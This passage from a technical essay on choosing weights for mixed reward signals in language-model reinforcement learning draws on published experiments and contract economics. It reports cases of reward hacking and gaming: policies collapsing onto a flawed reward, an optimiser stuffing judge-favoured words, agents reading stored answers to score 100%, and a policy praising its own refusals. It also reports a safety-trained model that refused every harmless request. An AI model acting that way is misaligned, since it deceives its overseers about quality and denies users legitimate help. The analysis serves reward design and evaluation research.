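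Li and colleagues tested this by adding a deliberately flawed reward for any negative final answer, although the right answer was negative in only about 5% of the problems. After training with weights of 0.9 on correctness and 0.1 on the flawed reward, a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 model gave negative answers 99.9% of the time. It solved 4.0% of the test problems within four attempts, compared with 48.1% after training on correctness alone. Every other weight they tried for the flawed reward on this model, up to 0.5, led to the same result, but more slowly when the weight was smaller. A 4-billion-parameter model trained with the 0.9 and 0.1 weights was almost unaffected, solving 61.6% of the problems compared with 63.4% after training on correctness alone.

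The larger model did fail when the second reward, again with a weight of 0.1, was given for answers under 200 tokens. Its answers shrank to nine tokens on average, and it solved 21.3% of the problems. The limit was strict, since the model's answers averaged 310 tokens after training on correctness alone, but short correct solutions existed. A weight that is safe for one model and reward component may therefore fail for another.

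Separate normalisation did not prevent these failures. With MO-GRPO, the larger model solved 21.7% of the problems with the length reward and 2.1% with the flawed reward. Equalising the rewards' spreads does not make the hard reward easier to earn. Li and colleagues, like the NVIDIA team, had more success when they gave the easy reward only for correct answers.

Zheng and colleagues identify another way in which difficulty affects influence after separate normalisation. A reward contributes nothing in groups where every answer gets the same score. If a yes-or-no reward has success rate p and the group has G answers, the chance that it varies within the group is

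1 − pᴳ − (1 − p)ᴳ

If each response has a 50% chance of earning a reward, almost 100% of groups of 16 will contain both responses that earn it and responses that don't. If the chance is 2%, about 28% will. For groups of four, the figures are 88% and 8%. A rarely earned reward therefore influences far fewer updates than an easier one, even when both have the same stated weight and the same spread within these mixed groups.

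### Equal spread is not equal importance

Normalising each reward separately also changes what the stated weights mean. One point of the metric is now worth

(w/σₘ)/((1 − w)/σⱼ)

points of judged score, so the exchange rate depends on the group. With w = 0.5 and spreads of 0.20 for the metric and 0.05 for the judge, a metric point is worth 0.25 judged points. If the policy learns to satisfy the metric almost every time and its spread falls to 0.02, the same point is worth 2.5. The component that the policy has nearly mastered has become ten times as expensive to neglect. *RVPO* (2026) adds that a high score on one normalised reward can still compensate for a low score on another.

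A small spread may also be mostly noise. Suppose a judge gives half of a group's answers 0.80 and the other half 0.81. The standard deviation is 0.005, so the normalised scores are −1 and +1, the same as for 0.20 and 0.90. If the raw scores were simply added, the 0.01 difference would hardly matter next to a metric with a spread of 0.20. Normalising the metric and the judge's score separately gives them equal influence, even if the judge's 0.01 difference is noise.

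*Many Right Answers, One Training Example* (2026) describes an extreme case with a single reward. It trained a model to recommend items, and the reward was the share of up to 40 people who had named an item. In some groups, only one answer matched an item, which only one person had named. Dividing by the tiny standard deviation gave that answer the same advantage as a match to an item that all 40 had named. One training run diverged after about 850 steps, but another, with a control on length, trained normally. The paper therefore treats the amplification as a worst case.

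Fan, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking*, tested equal influence more directly. They studied judges that score an answer on several criteria. They define a criterion's reward gain as the average score of answers that truly met it minus the average score of answers that did not. The criterion's effective coefficient is its stated weight times its reward gain. They then used the true labels to rescale the scores so that every criterion had the same gain.

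This made the rankings worse. With a 7-billion-parameter Mistral judge, the share of answer groups ranked entirely correctly fell from 75.3% to 70.3% on one dataset and from 14.9% to 12.4% on another, partly because dividing by a small gain enlarges the errors on that criterion. A judge that barely separates good answers from bad ones on a criterion may be unable to assess it well, so a small influence may be appropriate. Fan and colleagues found one exception, a slight improvement on the second dataset when they reduced the scores to yes or no.

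Giving the rewards equal influence can also keep training from achieving much. Ichihara and colleagues trained Qwen on general instructions with a reward model that tends to favour long answers and a second reward for matching the length of a reference answer. GRPO raised the reward model's score from 5.55 to 5.81 and lowered the length score from 0.42 to 0.36. MO-GRPO barely changed either score, ending at 5.51 and 0.44, so the policy had learned very little. Ichihara and colleagues consider this the right result when rewards conflict.

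Verma goes further and warns against normalising every reward, because this dilutes the signal for correctness. The evidence is four unsuccessful runs with variants of GDPO. These are weak evidence against the method itself, because one ran out of memory and the variants also changed the rewards.

Several newer methods adjust each reward's influence during training, but not all in the same direction. Zheng and colleagues give more weight to rewards that vary in few groups. With this correction, a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model reached 99% compliance with a length limit by step 59 instead of step 111. But a reward also stops varying when the policy has nearly mastered it, so the correction kept strengthening the length reward. At step 50 the model's accuracy was 58.8%, compared with 60.8% for GDPO. *Learn What's Left, Not What's Mastered* (2026) proposes the opposite adjustment, moving weight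 away from rewards the policy already earns.

Jiang and colleagues multiply each normalised reward by its stated weight and its spread. The spread cancels, which leaves

A = Σₖ wₖ·(rₖ − r̄ₖ)/Σₖ wₖ·σₖ

The numerator is the same as in plain GRPO, so the components keep their relative influence and only the size of the update changes. This method reached 42.2% and 47.5% in the mathematics runs, ahead of both the plain sum and GDPO. Hu and colleagues also keep the original numerator, and their method had the best coding average at all four model sizes they tested. These gains cannot come from giving the components equal influence, which suggests that part of the problem with GRPO on summed rewards is how strongly it updates on each group.

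Ichihara and colleagues acknowledge that giving each reward equal influence is wrong when one goal matters more, such as safety over style, or when one reward is less reliable. They suggest multiplying each normalised reward by a stated weight, but leave open how to choose the weights.

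## How are the weights tuned on validation data?

After rescaling the components, the designer still has to choose their weights, usually by comparing candidates on validation data, which are examples not used in training. The designer can train one policy per candidate weight and compare the results, fit the weights to answers that someone has already ranked, or pick the weights whose scores agree best with known outcomes. Training a policy per weight takes by far the most compute, but it is the only one of these methods that tests how a policy behaves when trained on the reward.

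### Training one policy per weight

In a sweep, the developer picks several candidate weights and trains a copy of the same starting model with each. Each trained policy then answers the validation prompts. The developer scores the answers using a measure that isn't part of the reward and keeps the weight whose policy scored best.

Liu and Tang (2026), in *Do Language Models Need Music Supervision?*, ran such a sweep on a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model that writes tunes in a text notation. Each prompt sets constraints, such as a key, a length or a form like AABA, and programs check them all. A malformed tune earns nothing. Any other tune earns

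R = λ·s + (1 − λ)·A

where s is the average credit over the requested constraints and A is 1 if the tune meets all of them and 0 otherwise. There is no judge in this reward, but a designer would tune the weight on a judge in the same way. The results below are the shares of benchmark items on which the tune met every constraint.

| λ | Six original test suites (1,180 items) | Two later suites (1,000 items) | All items |
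|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 74.3% | 31.1% | 54.5% |
| 0.5 | 69.6% | 27.4% | 50.2% |
| 0.7 | 78.7% | 33.6% | 58.0% |
| 1 | 74.4% | 32.8% | 55.3% |

Liu and Tang present the sweep as a check on their default of 0.7, which came out best. On the two later suites, which they added after finalising the reward, the default's lead over the runner-up shrinks from 4.3 points to 0.8. The later items are also harder, which could compress the differences, but one would expect a smaller lead on newer data if the original suites had influenced the design.

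Oddly, λ = 0.5 did worse than both 0 and 0.7. The effect of λ may really be that uneven, or the run at 0.5 may have been unlucky, since each weight had only one run, with one random seed and 300 updates. Liu and Tang report that the differences are statistically significant, but their test compares two trained models item by item. It shows that those two models differ, but not that training again with the same values of λ would produce the same difference.

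A second sweep, which started from a copy of the model already trained on traditional Irish tunes, gives some support to λ = 0.7. On 120 items that required a musical form, the trained model succeeded on 97 at λ = 0.7, 51 at λ = 0.5 and 39 at λ = 1. In most failures, the model wrote the same four-bar phrase four times, which satisfies the rule that the A sections must match but breaks the rule that B must differ. It did this on 15 items at 0.7, 65 at 0.5 and 74 at 1. On the same items, 0.7 beat 0.5 by 38 percentage points in this sweep but by only 8 in the first, so the weight's effect depended heavily on the starting model.

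Sweeps become impractical as the number of components grows. Trying five values for each of three weights takes 125 training runs, before any repeats with new seeds.

### Fitting the weights to ranked answers

A cheaper method is to choose weights that put a fixed set of answers in the right order. OpenAI used it to teach chatbots when and how to refuse requests, as Mu, Helyar and colleagues (2024) describe in *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety*. Their total reward is

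R_tot = R_rm + Σᵢ wᵢ·φᵢ

Here R_rm comes from a reward model trained only on helpfulness. Most of the features φᵢ are probabilities that a language model answers yes to a question about the reply, such as whether it contains a short apology or criticises the user. A few others combine these probabilities into classes such as "ideal" or "contains disallowed content".

To fit the weights, OpenAI had a model write four answers to each of about 6,700 prompts. For a request that the chatbot should refuse, these might be an ideal refusal, two refusals with flaws such as a judgmental tone, and an answer with the forbidden content. Written rules determine their order. The fitting procedure then minimises the average, over all pairs in which one answer should rank higher, of the hinge loss

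max(0, 1 + R_tot(worse) − R_tot(better))

The loss is zero when the better answer scores at least 1 point higher than the worse one. Suppose the helpfulness model gives 1.0 to a polite refusal and 2.2 to a harmful answer. With all weights at zero, the loss is 1 + 2.2 − 1.0 = 2.2. If the weights add 1.0 for refusing and subtract 1.5 for disallowed content, the totals become 2.0 and 0.7, and the loss is zero.

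Each type of response has only about 20 weights, so fitting them takes a few minutes on a laptop. OpenAI could then check how often a flawed answer outranked the ideal one on prompts not used in the fit, and change the features before starting a training run. Mu and colleagues estimate that about 300 prompts per category are enough.

Members of the research team rated the trained models' answers without seeing which model wrote them. F1 is the harmonic mean of the first two columns.

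| Training | Answers without unsafe content | Harmless requests not refused | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness reward only | 93.6% | 98.1% | 95.8 |
| Human safety ratings | 100.0% | 84.7% | 91.7 |
| Rule Based Rewards | 97.3% | 97.0% | 97.1 |

Rule Based Rewards clearly outperform human safety ratings, but this test alone does not establish their 1.3-point lead over the helpfulness reward, because the standard errors are 0.7 and 0.8. However, on 790 unsafe prompts from real conversations, a separate safety classifier rated 95.2% of the answers from the model with Rule Based Rewards as safe, compared with 85.7% from the helpfulness-only model.

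Fitting the weights affected F1 much less than it affected the style of refusals. On a smaller model, OpenAI compared the fitted weights with evenly spaced, hand-set weights and with the same hand-set weights multiplied by ten. F1 was 94.1 with the fitted weights, 93.1 with the hand-set ones and 92.9 with the larger ones, with standard errors of nearly a point. The share of refusals with the ideal style was 76.7%, 2.9% and 67.5%, respectively.

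### Matching known outcomes

Some validation data has outcomes, such as test results or human ratings, but no ranking of answers. The developer then searches for the weights that make the total score agree with those outcomes most often.

*EVALBUILDER* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes an AI agent that did this without being told to use a weighted sum. The agent had to build a cheap substitute for SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software repairs. It scored answers by adding scores from program tests, a judge of correctness and some structural checks, then compared the resulting ranking of seven models with their known ranking on the real benchmark. After trying seven sets of weights, it chose 55% for tests, 20% for the judge and 25% for structure. It then averaged two judges, searched again and settled on 45/30/25. Both mixtures ordered 75% of the model pairs correctly,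 and the second correlated slightly more strongly with the real scores.

Seven models provide only about 20 usable pairs, so ordering one more pair correctly adds 5 percentage points. Four of the agent's first seven mixtures reached 70%, one pair behind the winning mixture. When Zhu and colleagues collected fresh answers from the same seven models, the finished benchmark ordered 55% of pairs correctly, compared with 50% for guessing. The agent had changed the scorer again in the meantime, so the weights may not fully explain the drop. Reward hacking cannot explain it, because no model was training against this score.

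*Before the Rollout Ends* (Yao, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) uses a more careful search to set the weights for scoring unfinished attempts at programming tasks. A judge marks each attempt on several criteria, and the score is their weighted average. A stronger model writes the criteria and proposes weights, but it often gives too much weight to secondary behaviour. The search therefore changes one weight at a time and keeps the value that best predicts which of two attempts will do better on the final tests. It then tries replacing one criterion with another. To avoid weights that depend on small judging errors, it averages the accuracy of these predictions over 200 copies of the scores with random errors added.

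The new weights raised agreement with the test results from 66.4% to 72.9% on 3,410 held-out pairs. Yao and colleagues split the data by pair, so the held-out pairs were not fully independent of the fitting set. If attempt A is paired with B in the fitting set and with C in the held-out set, the search has already used information about A.

During training, agreement was only 60.9%, though Yao and colleagues caution that the two figures are not directly comparable, partly because the policy's behaviour had changed. Even so, a 9-billion-parameter model trained on the reward solved 51.6% of test tasks, up from 44.5%, while training on the real test results reached 49.7%. A score that predicts outcomes only moderately well can evidently still be a good training signal.

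Reward models that rate several qualities also need weights if a developer wants a single score. *HelpSteer2* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2024) describes human ratings that NVIDIA collected for helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. NVIDIA's large reward model predicts all five ratings (*Nemotron-4 340B Technical Report*, 2024).

Data of this kind determine some weights much better than others. Correctness has a correlation of 0.94 with helpfulness, so moving weight from one to the other barely changes the ranking of answers. Verbosity has a correlation of 0.06 with helpfulness, so there is little reason to reward it. Its best weight could be negative if the other four predictions are slightly too high for long answers. Wang and colleagues tested the large model on RewardBench, where it averaged 92.0% on the main categories but 67.4% on an optional collection of older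 test sets. A developer who tunes the five weights on one of these collections may get different weights than by tuning on the other, and can no longer use the tuning collection as an independent test.

### Scarce data on the real goal

Developers often have a little direct evidence about the real goal, such as a few hundred human ratings, and much more data on a proxy. Chou (2026), in *Blending Proxy Metrics with a North Star*, works out how to combine the two in A/B tests at Netflix, which compare versions of a product on random groups of users. The "north star" is the outcome the company really wants, such as subscribers staying. Most changes affect it too little for an ordinary test to detect, whereas effects on a proxy such as viewing activity are easier to see. Chou combines them as

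Z = a·P + (1 − a)·Y

where P and Y are the measured effects on the proxy and the north star. The company launches a change if Z is significantly above zero. The best a is the one that makes the expected gain in the north star from these launches as large as possible. For large enough tests, the best weights on P and Y are approximately proportional to

(Σ + (1 + z²)·2Ω/n)⁻¹ · Γ

The matrix Σ describes how the true effects vary and move together across experiments, and Ω describes the noise in individual users' data. The number n is the size of each group, and z is the significance threshold. Γ lists the covariance of each true effect with the true effect on the north star, so it is the last column of Σ. As n grows, the noise term shrinks to zero and the formula approaches Σ⁻¹Γ, which equals (0, 1) and puts all the weight on the north star.

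Chou runs simulations in which the true effects on the two measures have a correlation of 0.8. In these simulations, the formula gives the proxy a weight of about 0.93 for groups of 1,000 users, 0.21 for groups of 10,000 and 0.02 for groups of 100,000. The proxy's true effects vary ten times as much as the north star's in this example, so the proxy still has the larger influence on Z at a weight of 0.21. A better proxy should get more weight at any sample size. A more precise proxy should also get more weight when the threshold z is strict, even if it is less closely tied to the goal.

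The same reasoning applies to a developer choosing between trained policies with few human ratings for each. It is less safe for designing a training reward, because Σ comes from past experiments and a policy under training can change the relationship between the proxy and the goal.

### Why the winning score is too high

When a developer tries several weights and picks the one with the highest validation score, that score is usually too high, though the weight may still be a good choice. Suppose four weights are equally good, but luck in training and testing gives each score a standard deviation of 2 points. The highest of the four scores will be about 2.1 points above the true value on average. With ten weights the excess is about 3.1 points, and with twenty about 3.7.

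Small validation sets make this worse. Wahi (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle*, describes tuning a judge's instructions so that its ratings of code matched reference ratings on a five-point scale. On the 15 code directories used for tuning (10, according to another passage), the judge gave exactly the reference rating 80% of the time. On the full set of 54, it did so 51.9% of the time. Wahi tuned a prompt, not a weight, but choosing the best of several versions on a few cases carries the same risk.

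Agreement on 12 out of 15 cases is weak evidence. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 55% to 93%, and that doesn't account for the choice of the best version. The labels may also explain part of the drop to 51.9%, because engineers had rated only 15 of the 54 directories and a model calibrated to their ratings had labelled the other 39. The 51.9% is itself slightly inflated, because it is the best result from six rounds of changes that Wahi compared on the same 54 directories. The first five rounds each matched the labels on 23 to 25 directories, and the sixth matched them on 28.

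### Why a good weight can stop working

The best weight also depends on how long training lasts. In the planted-bias experiment on health questions, the smallest bonus only delayed reward hacking until step 133. A developer who stopped every run at step 100 would have seen no hacking with that bonus and might have chosen it for a much longer run. The music sweep used 300 updates at every weight, so it doesn't show which weight would be best after 3,000. Short runs can rule out weights that fail early, but the final comparison needs runs of the full training length, unless the method adjusts the weight during training.

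Fitting weights to existing answers has a related problem, because those answers come from policies that have not yet learned to game the reward. If no answer in the validation set is stuffed with keywords, the data can't show how heavily to penalize keyword stuffing. OpenAI's method partly avoids this by asking a model to write deliberately bad answers, but it covers only the flaws the designers thought of.

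The human ratings that OpenAI used as a comparison had a gap of this kind. Only a third of the harmless prompts had an example of a refusal with a low rating. The first policy trained on these data had a perfect safety score but refused every harmless request in the evaluation set. The team found the problem only after training and fixed it by adding a refusal as a bad answer to every harmless prompt. More data of the original kind might not have helped. Even with unlimited data, the weights that predict quality best can be the wrong ones to train on.

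### When the same judge does both jobs

If the judge in the reward also scores the validation answers, tuning favours the weight that gives that judge the most influence. In the reward w·m + (1 − w)·j, where m is the metric and j is the judge's score, setting w = 0 trains the policy on j alone. Barring noise or training failures, that setting should also score highest on validation, so the metric would be dropped. This is true even if j rises because the policy is exploiting the judge's bias.

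Wahi describes an automatic optimiser that rewrote an agent's instructions to raise a judge's score. The optimiser found that the judge gave higher scores to explanations containing certain words, and it instructed the agent to use them in every explanation. The share of explanations that passed rose from 23.1% to 80.0%, but the agent became no better at finding defects.

OpenAI had a milder version of this problem. Its automatic evaluation of the safety models used the same yes-or-no questions as the reward, though with new prompts and without the fitted weights. Mu and colleagues acknowledge that the evaluation and the reward could share errors. Their human evaluation ranked the three training methods in the same order, so shared errors probably did not produce the result.

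### A sounder procedure

These problems suggest the following procedure for choosing a weight.

1. Before tuning, divide the prompts into training, validation and test sets, and keep closely related prompts together. Yao and colleagues did this for their trained policies by separating software repositories as far as the data allowed, which is a stronger test than their split by pairs.
2. Use ranked answers or known outcomes to narrow the range of weights. Then train policies with the few that remain, each for the full planned length and with several random seeds.
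3. Collect fresh answers from the trained policies on the validation prompts. Score them with an evaluator that shares neither its model nor its instructions with the reward, and have people read a sample, since two different judges can share a weakness. If human ratings are scarce, a blend like Chou's can combine them with the automatic scores.
4. Compare averages over the seeds. If several neighbouring weights do about equally well, choose one from the middle of that range in preference to an isolated peak.
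5. Evaluate the chosen policy once on the test set, and report that score instead of the validation score.

The test set has to be large enough to detect the differences that matter. At a pass rate near 50%, the standard error is about 5 points with 100 prompts and 1.6 points with 1,000. Wahi's largest suite had 81 cases for tuning and 19 held out. One round of optimisation raised the pass rate by 11.1 points on the tuning cases and 10.5 points on the held-out cases. The similar gains are encouraging, but each held-out case accounted for more than 5 points. In the smaller suites, which had four to eight held-out cases, each accounted for 12 to 25 points, and Wahi considers those results useful only for spotting gross failures.

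Wahi also recommends planting a test case that no honest answer can pass, so that a perfect score is a reason to look for cheating. The idea came from a faulty test case that required an objection to an ordinary full stop. Agents that had found the stored answers passed it and scored 100% on the suite. The same system scored 68.1% without access to the files containing those answers.

If the developer readjusts the weights because the test score is disappointing, the test set has become validation data, and the new weights need to be evaluated on a different test set.

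## Why can the weights that best predict quality be wrong as a target?

The weights that best predict quality depend on how large each score's errors are on existing answers. They can be very different from the weights that make a good training target, which depend on how far a policy can raise each score without improving the answer.

### The weights that predict best

Let q be the true quality of an answer, and suppose the metric and the judge each equal q plus an error:

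m = q + e₁ and j = q + e₂

The errors average zero, are independent of q and of each other, and have variances s₁² and s₂². The mixture w·m + (1 − w)·j then equals q plus an error with variance

w²·s₁² + (1 − w)²·s₂²

This is smallest when w·s₁² = (1 − w)·s₂², which gives

w = s₂²/(s₁² + s₂²)

So each score's best weight is inversely proportional to its error variance. If the error variance is 1 for the metric and 4 for the judge, the best weights are 0.8 and 0.2, and the mixture's error variance is 0.80. Equal weights would give 1.25, so a mixture with poorly chosen weights can predict quality less accurately than the better score alone.

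A regression of quality on the two scores would also shrink both weights by the same factor, which doesn't change the ranking of answers. Correlation between the errors matters more. If e₁ and e₂ have a correlation of 0.5, the best weight on the judge drops to zero, and above 0.5 it is negative.

### What happens when the policy responds

The next model is an illustration and does not describe any particular training run. The policy chooses an amount x of real work on the answer, an amount g_m of gaming aimed at the metric (such as keyword stuffing) and an amount g_j of gaming aimed at the judge (such as flattery). The scores are

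m = x + a·g_m and j = x + b·g_j

where a and b are the points that a unit of gaming adds to each score. The policy maximises its reward minus a cost of ½(x² + g_m² + g_j²). The cost stands for whatever limits how far training moves the policy, such as a KL penalty or a fixed number of steps. Since the weights add up to one, the policy maximises

x + w·a·g_m + (1 − w)·b·g_j − ½(x² + g_m² + g_j²)

Setting each derivative to zero gives x = 1, g_m = w·a and g_j = (1 − w)·b. Real work is the same at every w, while gaming of each score grows in proportion to its weight, as in Hennessy and Goodhart's model. Total squared gaming is w²·a² + (1 − w)²·b², and it is least at

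w = b²/(a² + b²)

With a = 3 and b = 1, that is 0.1. The weight that predicted best was 0.8.

| w | Variance of prediction error | Gaming of metric | Gaming of judge | Total squared gaming |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 3.25 | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.90 |
| 0.5 | 1.25 | 1.5 | 0.5 | 2.50 |
| 0.8 | 0.80 | 2.4 | 0.2 | 5.80 |

The last column also shows how many points gaming adds to the reward. For the same real work, the policy receives a reward of 6.8 at w = 0.8 and 1.9 at w = 0.1.

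The second formula leaves out the error variances because random errors cancel out of the average reward, and the first leaves out the gaming yields a and b because the validation answers contain no gaming. For instance, a keyword count may follow quality closely in honest answers, but a policy can raise it with almost no effort. The two formulas agree only if a²/b² = s₁²/s₂², which in this example would require the judge to be twice as easy to game as the metric.

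The value of 0.1 assumes, among other things, that both kinds of gaming do equal harm. If a unit of squared judge gaming did nine times as much harm as a unit of squared metric gaming, the best w would be 0.5. It also assumes that both scores measure the same work. If only the metric measures whether a leaflet keeps to its word limit, w sets the entire incentive to keep to it, and 0.1 may be too low.

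The choice of weight also depends on the shape of the costs. When work and gaming have separate quadratic costs, gaming increases smoothly with the weight. If they instead share one budget, so that the cost depends only on their total, the policy puts everything into whichever activity adds most to the reward. A unit of real work adds 1, a unit of metric gaming adds 3w and a unit of judge gaming adds 1 − w. The policy therefore does only real work for any w between 0 and 1/3, and only metric gaming above 1/3, so this version has a range of safe weights rather than a single best one. Galanti, Bookseller and Ray (2025) point out in *Scalable Principal-Agent Contract Design via Gradient-Based Optimization* that closed-form formulas for the weights in such models rely on assumptions such as quadratic costs and normally distributed noise, and that most other cases need a numerical solution.

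The hardest assumption to meet in practice is that the designer knows a and b, which probably rise during training as the policy finds better tricks.

### Lessons from paying people

Economists have studied the same problem in employment contracts since well before anyone trained language models. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, consider a worker who divides effort among several tasks, each measured with some noise, and an employer who pays a fixed wage plus a bonus rate on each measurement. If the tasks don't affect each other's costs and the noises are independent, the best bonus rate for task i is

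Bᵢ/(1 + r·Cᵢᵢ·σᵢ²)

Here Bᵢ is the value to the employer of a little more of the task, σᵢ² is the variance of the noise, r is the worker's dislike of risk and Cᵢᵢ is how steeply the cost of effort rises. If the other variables all equal 1, noise variances of 1 and 4 give bonus rates of 0.5 and 0.2, a ratio of 2.5 to 1, whereas the ratio of the predictive weights was 4 to 1.

Noise lowers the bonus here only because the worker dislikes unpredictable pay. If the worker is indifferent to risk (r = 0), σᵢ² drops out of the formula. A policy trained to raise its average reward is closer to that case than to a risk-averse worker. Holmstrom and Milgrom add in a footnote that manipulation can replace noise in the model. If the worker can waste effort on inflating the measurement, a suitable cost for that effort gives exactly the same optimal bonuses. For AI training, it is probably more useful to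 read σᵢ² as manipulation than as noise.

*Learning Under Moral Hazard with Instrumental Regression and Generalized Method of Moments* (Zuo, 2024) models a worker who is indifferent to risk and can't fake the measurements. If multiplying all efforts by ρ multiplies their cost by ρᵏ, the best bonus rates are the tasks' true values divided by k, however noisy the measurements are. An ordinary regression on past data doesn't recover those values, because noise in a measurement shrinks its coefficient. Suppose two tasks are equally valuable, effort on each varies independently across workers with a variance of 1, and the measurements have noise variances of 1 and 4. The regression gives coefficients of 0.5 and 0.2, though the bonus rates should be equal. Zuo instead uses data from different contracts to see how results change when the bonus rates change. The nearest equivalent for a mixed reward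 is a sweep that trains one policy per weight.

So far every task has had a measurement. Holmstrom and Milgrom's best-known result concerns a task that has none. Their example is a teacher who can spend time on basic skills, which tests measure, or on higher-order thinking, which they assume no test can measure. If the test is free of noise, the best bonus rate for test scores is

B₁ − B₂·(C₁₂/C₂₂)

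The fraction C₁₂/C₂₂ is the amount of effort that leaves the unmeasured task for each unit added to the measured one. Suppose basic skills are worth 1 and thinking is worth 2. If each extra hour of test preparation takes 0.3 hours from thinking, the best rate is 0.4. At 0.5 hours the best rate is zero, and beyond that the school would do best to penalise high scores. If the two kinds of teaching support each other, so that the fraction is −0.3, the best rate rises to 1.6. These figures all assume a perfectly accurate test, so the differences between them are not due to measurement error.

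They also describe a case in which the best bonus is zero. A building contractor can spend time on finishing punctually or on care and courtesy. Only punctuality can be measured, but the job is worthless without care and courtesy. The contractor is content to work a certain number of hours for a fixed wage and will divide them as asked. With any bonus for punctuality, however, the contractor spends all the hours on that, and the job becomes worthless. A language model at the start of reinforcement learning is somewhat like this contractor, because it already writes decent answers without being rewarded for them. That may be why the checker-only training in Pyatkin and colleagues' experiments worsened the model's previously good answers to ordinary requests.

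### Adding a supervisor's opinion

*Subjective Performance Measures in Optimal Incentive Contracts* (Baker, Gibbons and Murphy, 1993 working paper, published in the *Quarterly Journal of Economics* in 1994) studies the closest economic analogue of a mixed reward, in which an employer combines an objective measure with a supervisor's subjective assessment. It opens with firms that used only an objective measure. Managers at Heinz received bonuses only if earnings grew every year, so they shifted the timing of shipments and prepaid for services to produce that growth. Sears paid its car mechanics according to the profit on repairs, and mechanics misled customers into authorising unnecessary repairs.

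In the model, a worker chooses an effort level e. The worker makes a valuable contribution with probability e, and the objective measure records a success with probability μ·e. The multiplier μ averages 1 but varies from day to day, and the worker knows its value before choosing e. When μ is 2, effort moves the measure twice as much as it moves the real contribution, and when μ is near 0, good work hardly registers. For a language model, the days would be prompts. With v as the variance of μ, the best bonus on the objective measure alone is

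1/(1 + v)

This is 0.5 at v = 1 and 0.2 at v = 4. The measure is fair on average, and the bonus shrinks only because the worker can exploit the days when it isn't fair.

If the supervisor sees the true contribution and pays a bonus of s for it, the best objective bonus becomes (1 − s)/(1 + v), so the metric supplies only the incentive that the supervisor's bonus doesn't. With s = 0.6 and v = 1 it is 0.2, and with s = 1 it is zero. The employer can't rely wholly on the supervisor because a subjective bonus is a promise no court can enforce, and a large one tempts the employer to break it. Training doesn't have this problem, because the program always gives the reward it computes. The paper's result that a better objective measure can sometimes support larger subjective bonuses, by making the relationship worth preserving, therefore doesn't carry over to training.

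A judge's weakness is that it can be fooled, and Baker and colleagues extend the model to cover this. The supervisor's assessment gets a multiplier of its own, and the worker can exploit the supervisor's biases just as it exploits the measure. If we drop the problem of broken promises, the best bonuses are easy to work out. With variances v for the measure and u for the supervisor, they are

- objective: u/(u + v + u·v)
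- subjective: v/(u + v + u·v)

With v = 3 and u = 1, the weights are 1/7 and 3/7, so the metric gets a quarter of the total weight. The weights are again inversely proportional to two variances, but these variances measure how unevenly each score rewards effort, not how noisy the score is when the worker isn't exploiting it.

The two bonuses also add up to less than 1. When both measures can be exploited, the best contract weakens the overall incentive as well as dividing it between them. A developer can do the same in training by multiplying the whole reward by a number below 1, which is equivalent to using a proportionally larger KL penalty. GRPO undoes this scaling when it divides by the group's standard deviation, so a developer using it would have to raise the KL penalty or stop training earlier.

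Baker and colleagues also consider a supervisor who learns μ after the fact and uses it to adjust the payment for the objective measure. The ideal rate is 1/μ, so success earns half as much on a day when the measure was twice as sensitive. This removes the distortion completely. No fixed weight can do that, because it values each point of the metric equally, however the policy obtained it. Lincoln Electric, a maker of welding equipment, used a looser version of this adjustment. Workers earned about half their pay from a piece rate and the rest from a bonus that depended on their supervisors' ratings of quality, dependability and cooperation, as well as output.

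*Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) applies both economic models to AI. A designer can easily reward a self-driving car for arriving quickly, but rewards for letting other drivers merge are much less reliable. The designer may therefore have to reward speed less strongly than is technically possible, or leave an easily measured outcome out of the reward altogether.

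Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield argue that a trained model can be in conflict with people even though, unlike a worker with interests of their own, it has only the reward it was given. The conflict arises as soon as the written reward differs from what people want, and they call systems in this position "weakly strategic". This seems mathematically right, since neither economic model needs the worker to have bad intentions. The unmeasured-task result depends on scarcity, which is a better reason for caution about the comparison than the model's lack of interests of its own. Teachers neglect thinking skills because their hours are limited. A language model has no fixed working day, so the result applies only where something else is limited, such as the length of an answer or the distance a KL penalty allows. Yuan and colleagues' mathematics model, which stopped attempting long solutions under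 a length limit, is a good example. Where better constraint-following doesn't make anything else worse, there is no economic reason to keep its weight low.

### Four ways a mixture can come apart

*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) describes four ways that optimising a proxy can break its link to the goal. The paper analyses a single metric and says that several metrics behave similarly. In a mixed reward, different components can fail in different ways at the same time.

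*Regressional* Goodhart comes from selecting on a noisy score, because the answer with the highest score tends to be lucky as well as good. If true quality has a variance of 1 and the mixture has the error variance of 0.80 found above, an answer that scores 2 points above average is only about 1.1 points better on average, or about 0.9 with equal weights. The most accurate weights are the right ones for this problem. *Embedded Agency* (2019) describes it as apparently the easiest of the four kinds of Goodhart to beat, by using Bayes' rule to discount high scores. It also does the least damage, since choosing a higher score still gives a better answer on average.

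*Extremal* Goodhart arises when optimisation reaches a region where the old relationship between the metric and quality no longer holds. Suppose a designer fits the weights on leaflets whose sentences average 12 to 25 words. Within that range, shorter sentences are easier to follow, so the readability formula's weight is justified. A policy trained on the formula may end up writing three-word sentences, which the data did not include. Manheim and Garrabrant distinguish two versions of this problem: either the fitted rule was always a simplification that happened to work within the observed range, or the relationship itself changes beyond some point. More data from the original range helps only a little with the first version and not at all with the second.

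In *causal* Goodhart, the proxy and the goal are correlated because of a third factor, so raising the proxy directly doesn't change the goal. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) gives answer length as an example. Informative answers tend to be both long and good, so a reward model may learn to favour length, and a policy can then make answers longer without adding information. Meta's chatbot, whose reward was a mixture, similarly learned to add the goodbyes that go with pleasant conversations. The illustrative model earlier in this section is also causal, since g_m and g_j raise the scores directly rather than by improving quality.

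*Adversarial* Goodhart requires another agent with goals of its own. In one variety, the cobra effect, the agent collects the reward by changing a factor that nobody had varied before. The name comes from a story about colonial India in which a bounty on dead cobras led people to breed them. The Llama policy that refused requests and then praised its own refusal fits this description, because ordinary answers don't contain such praise and nobody had needed to check how a judge would score it. Whether the case is truly adversarial depends on whether one credits the policy with goals, but training would have reinforced the trick either way. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* set this mechanism aside because its models were too weak to manipulate a proxy deliberately, and warned that its results might not hold for stronger ones.

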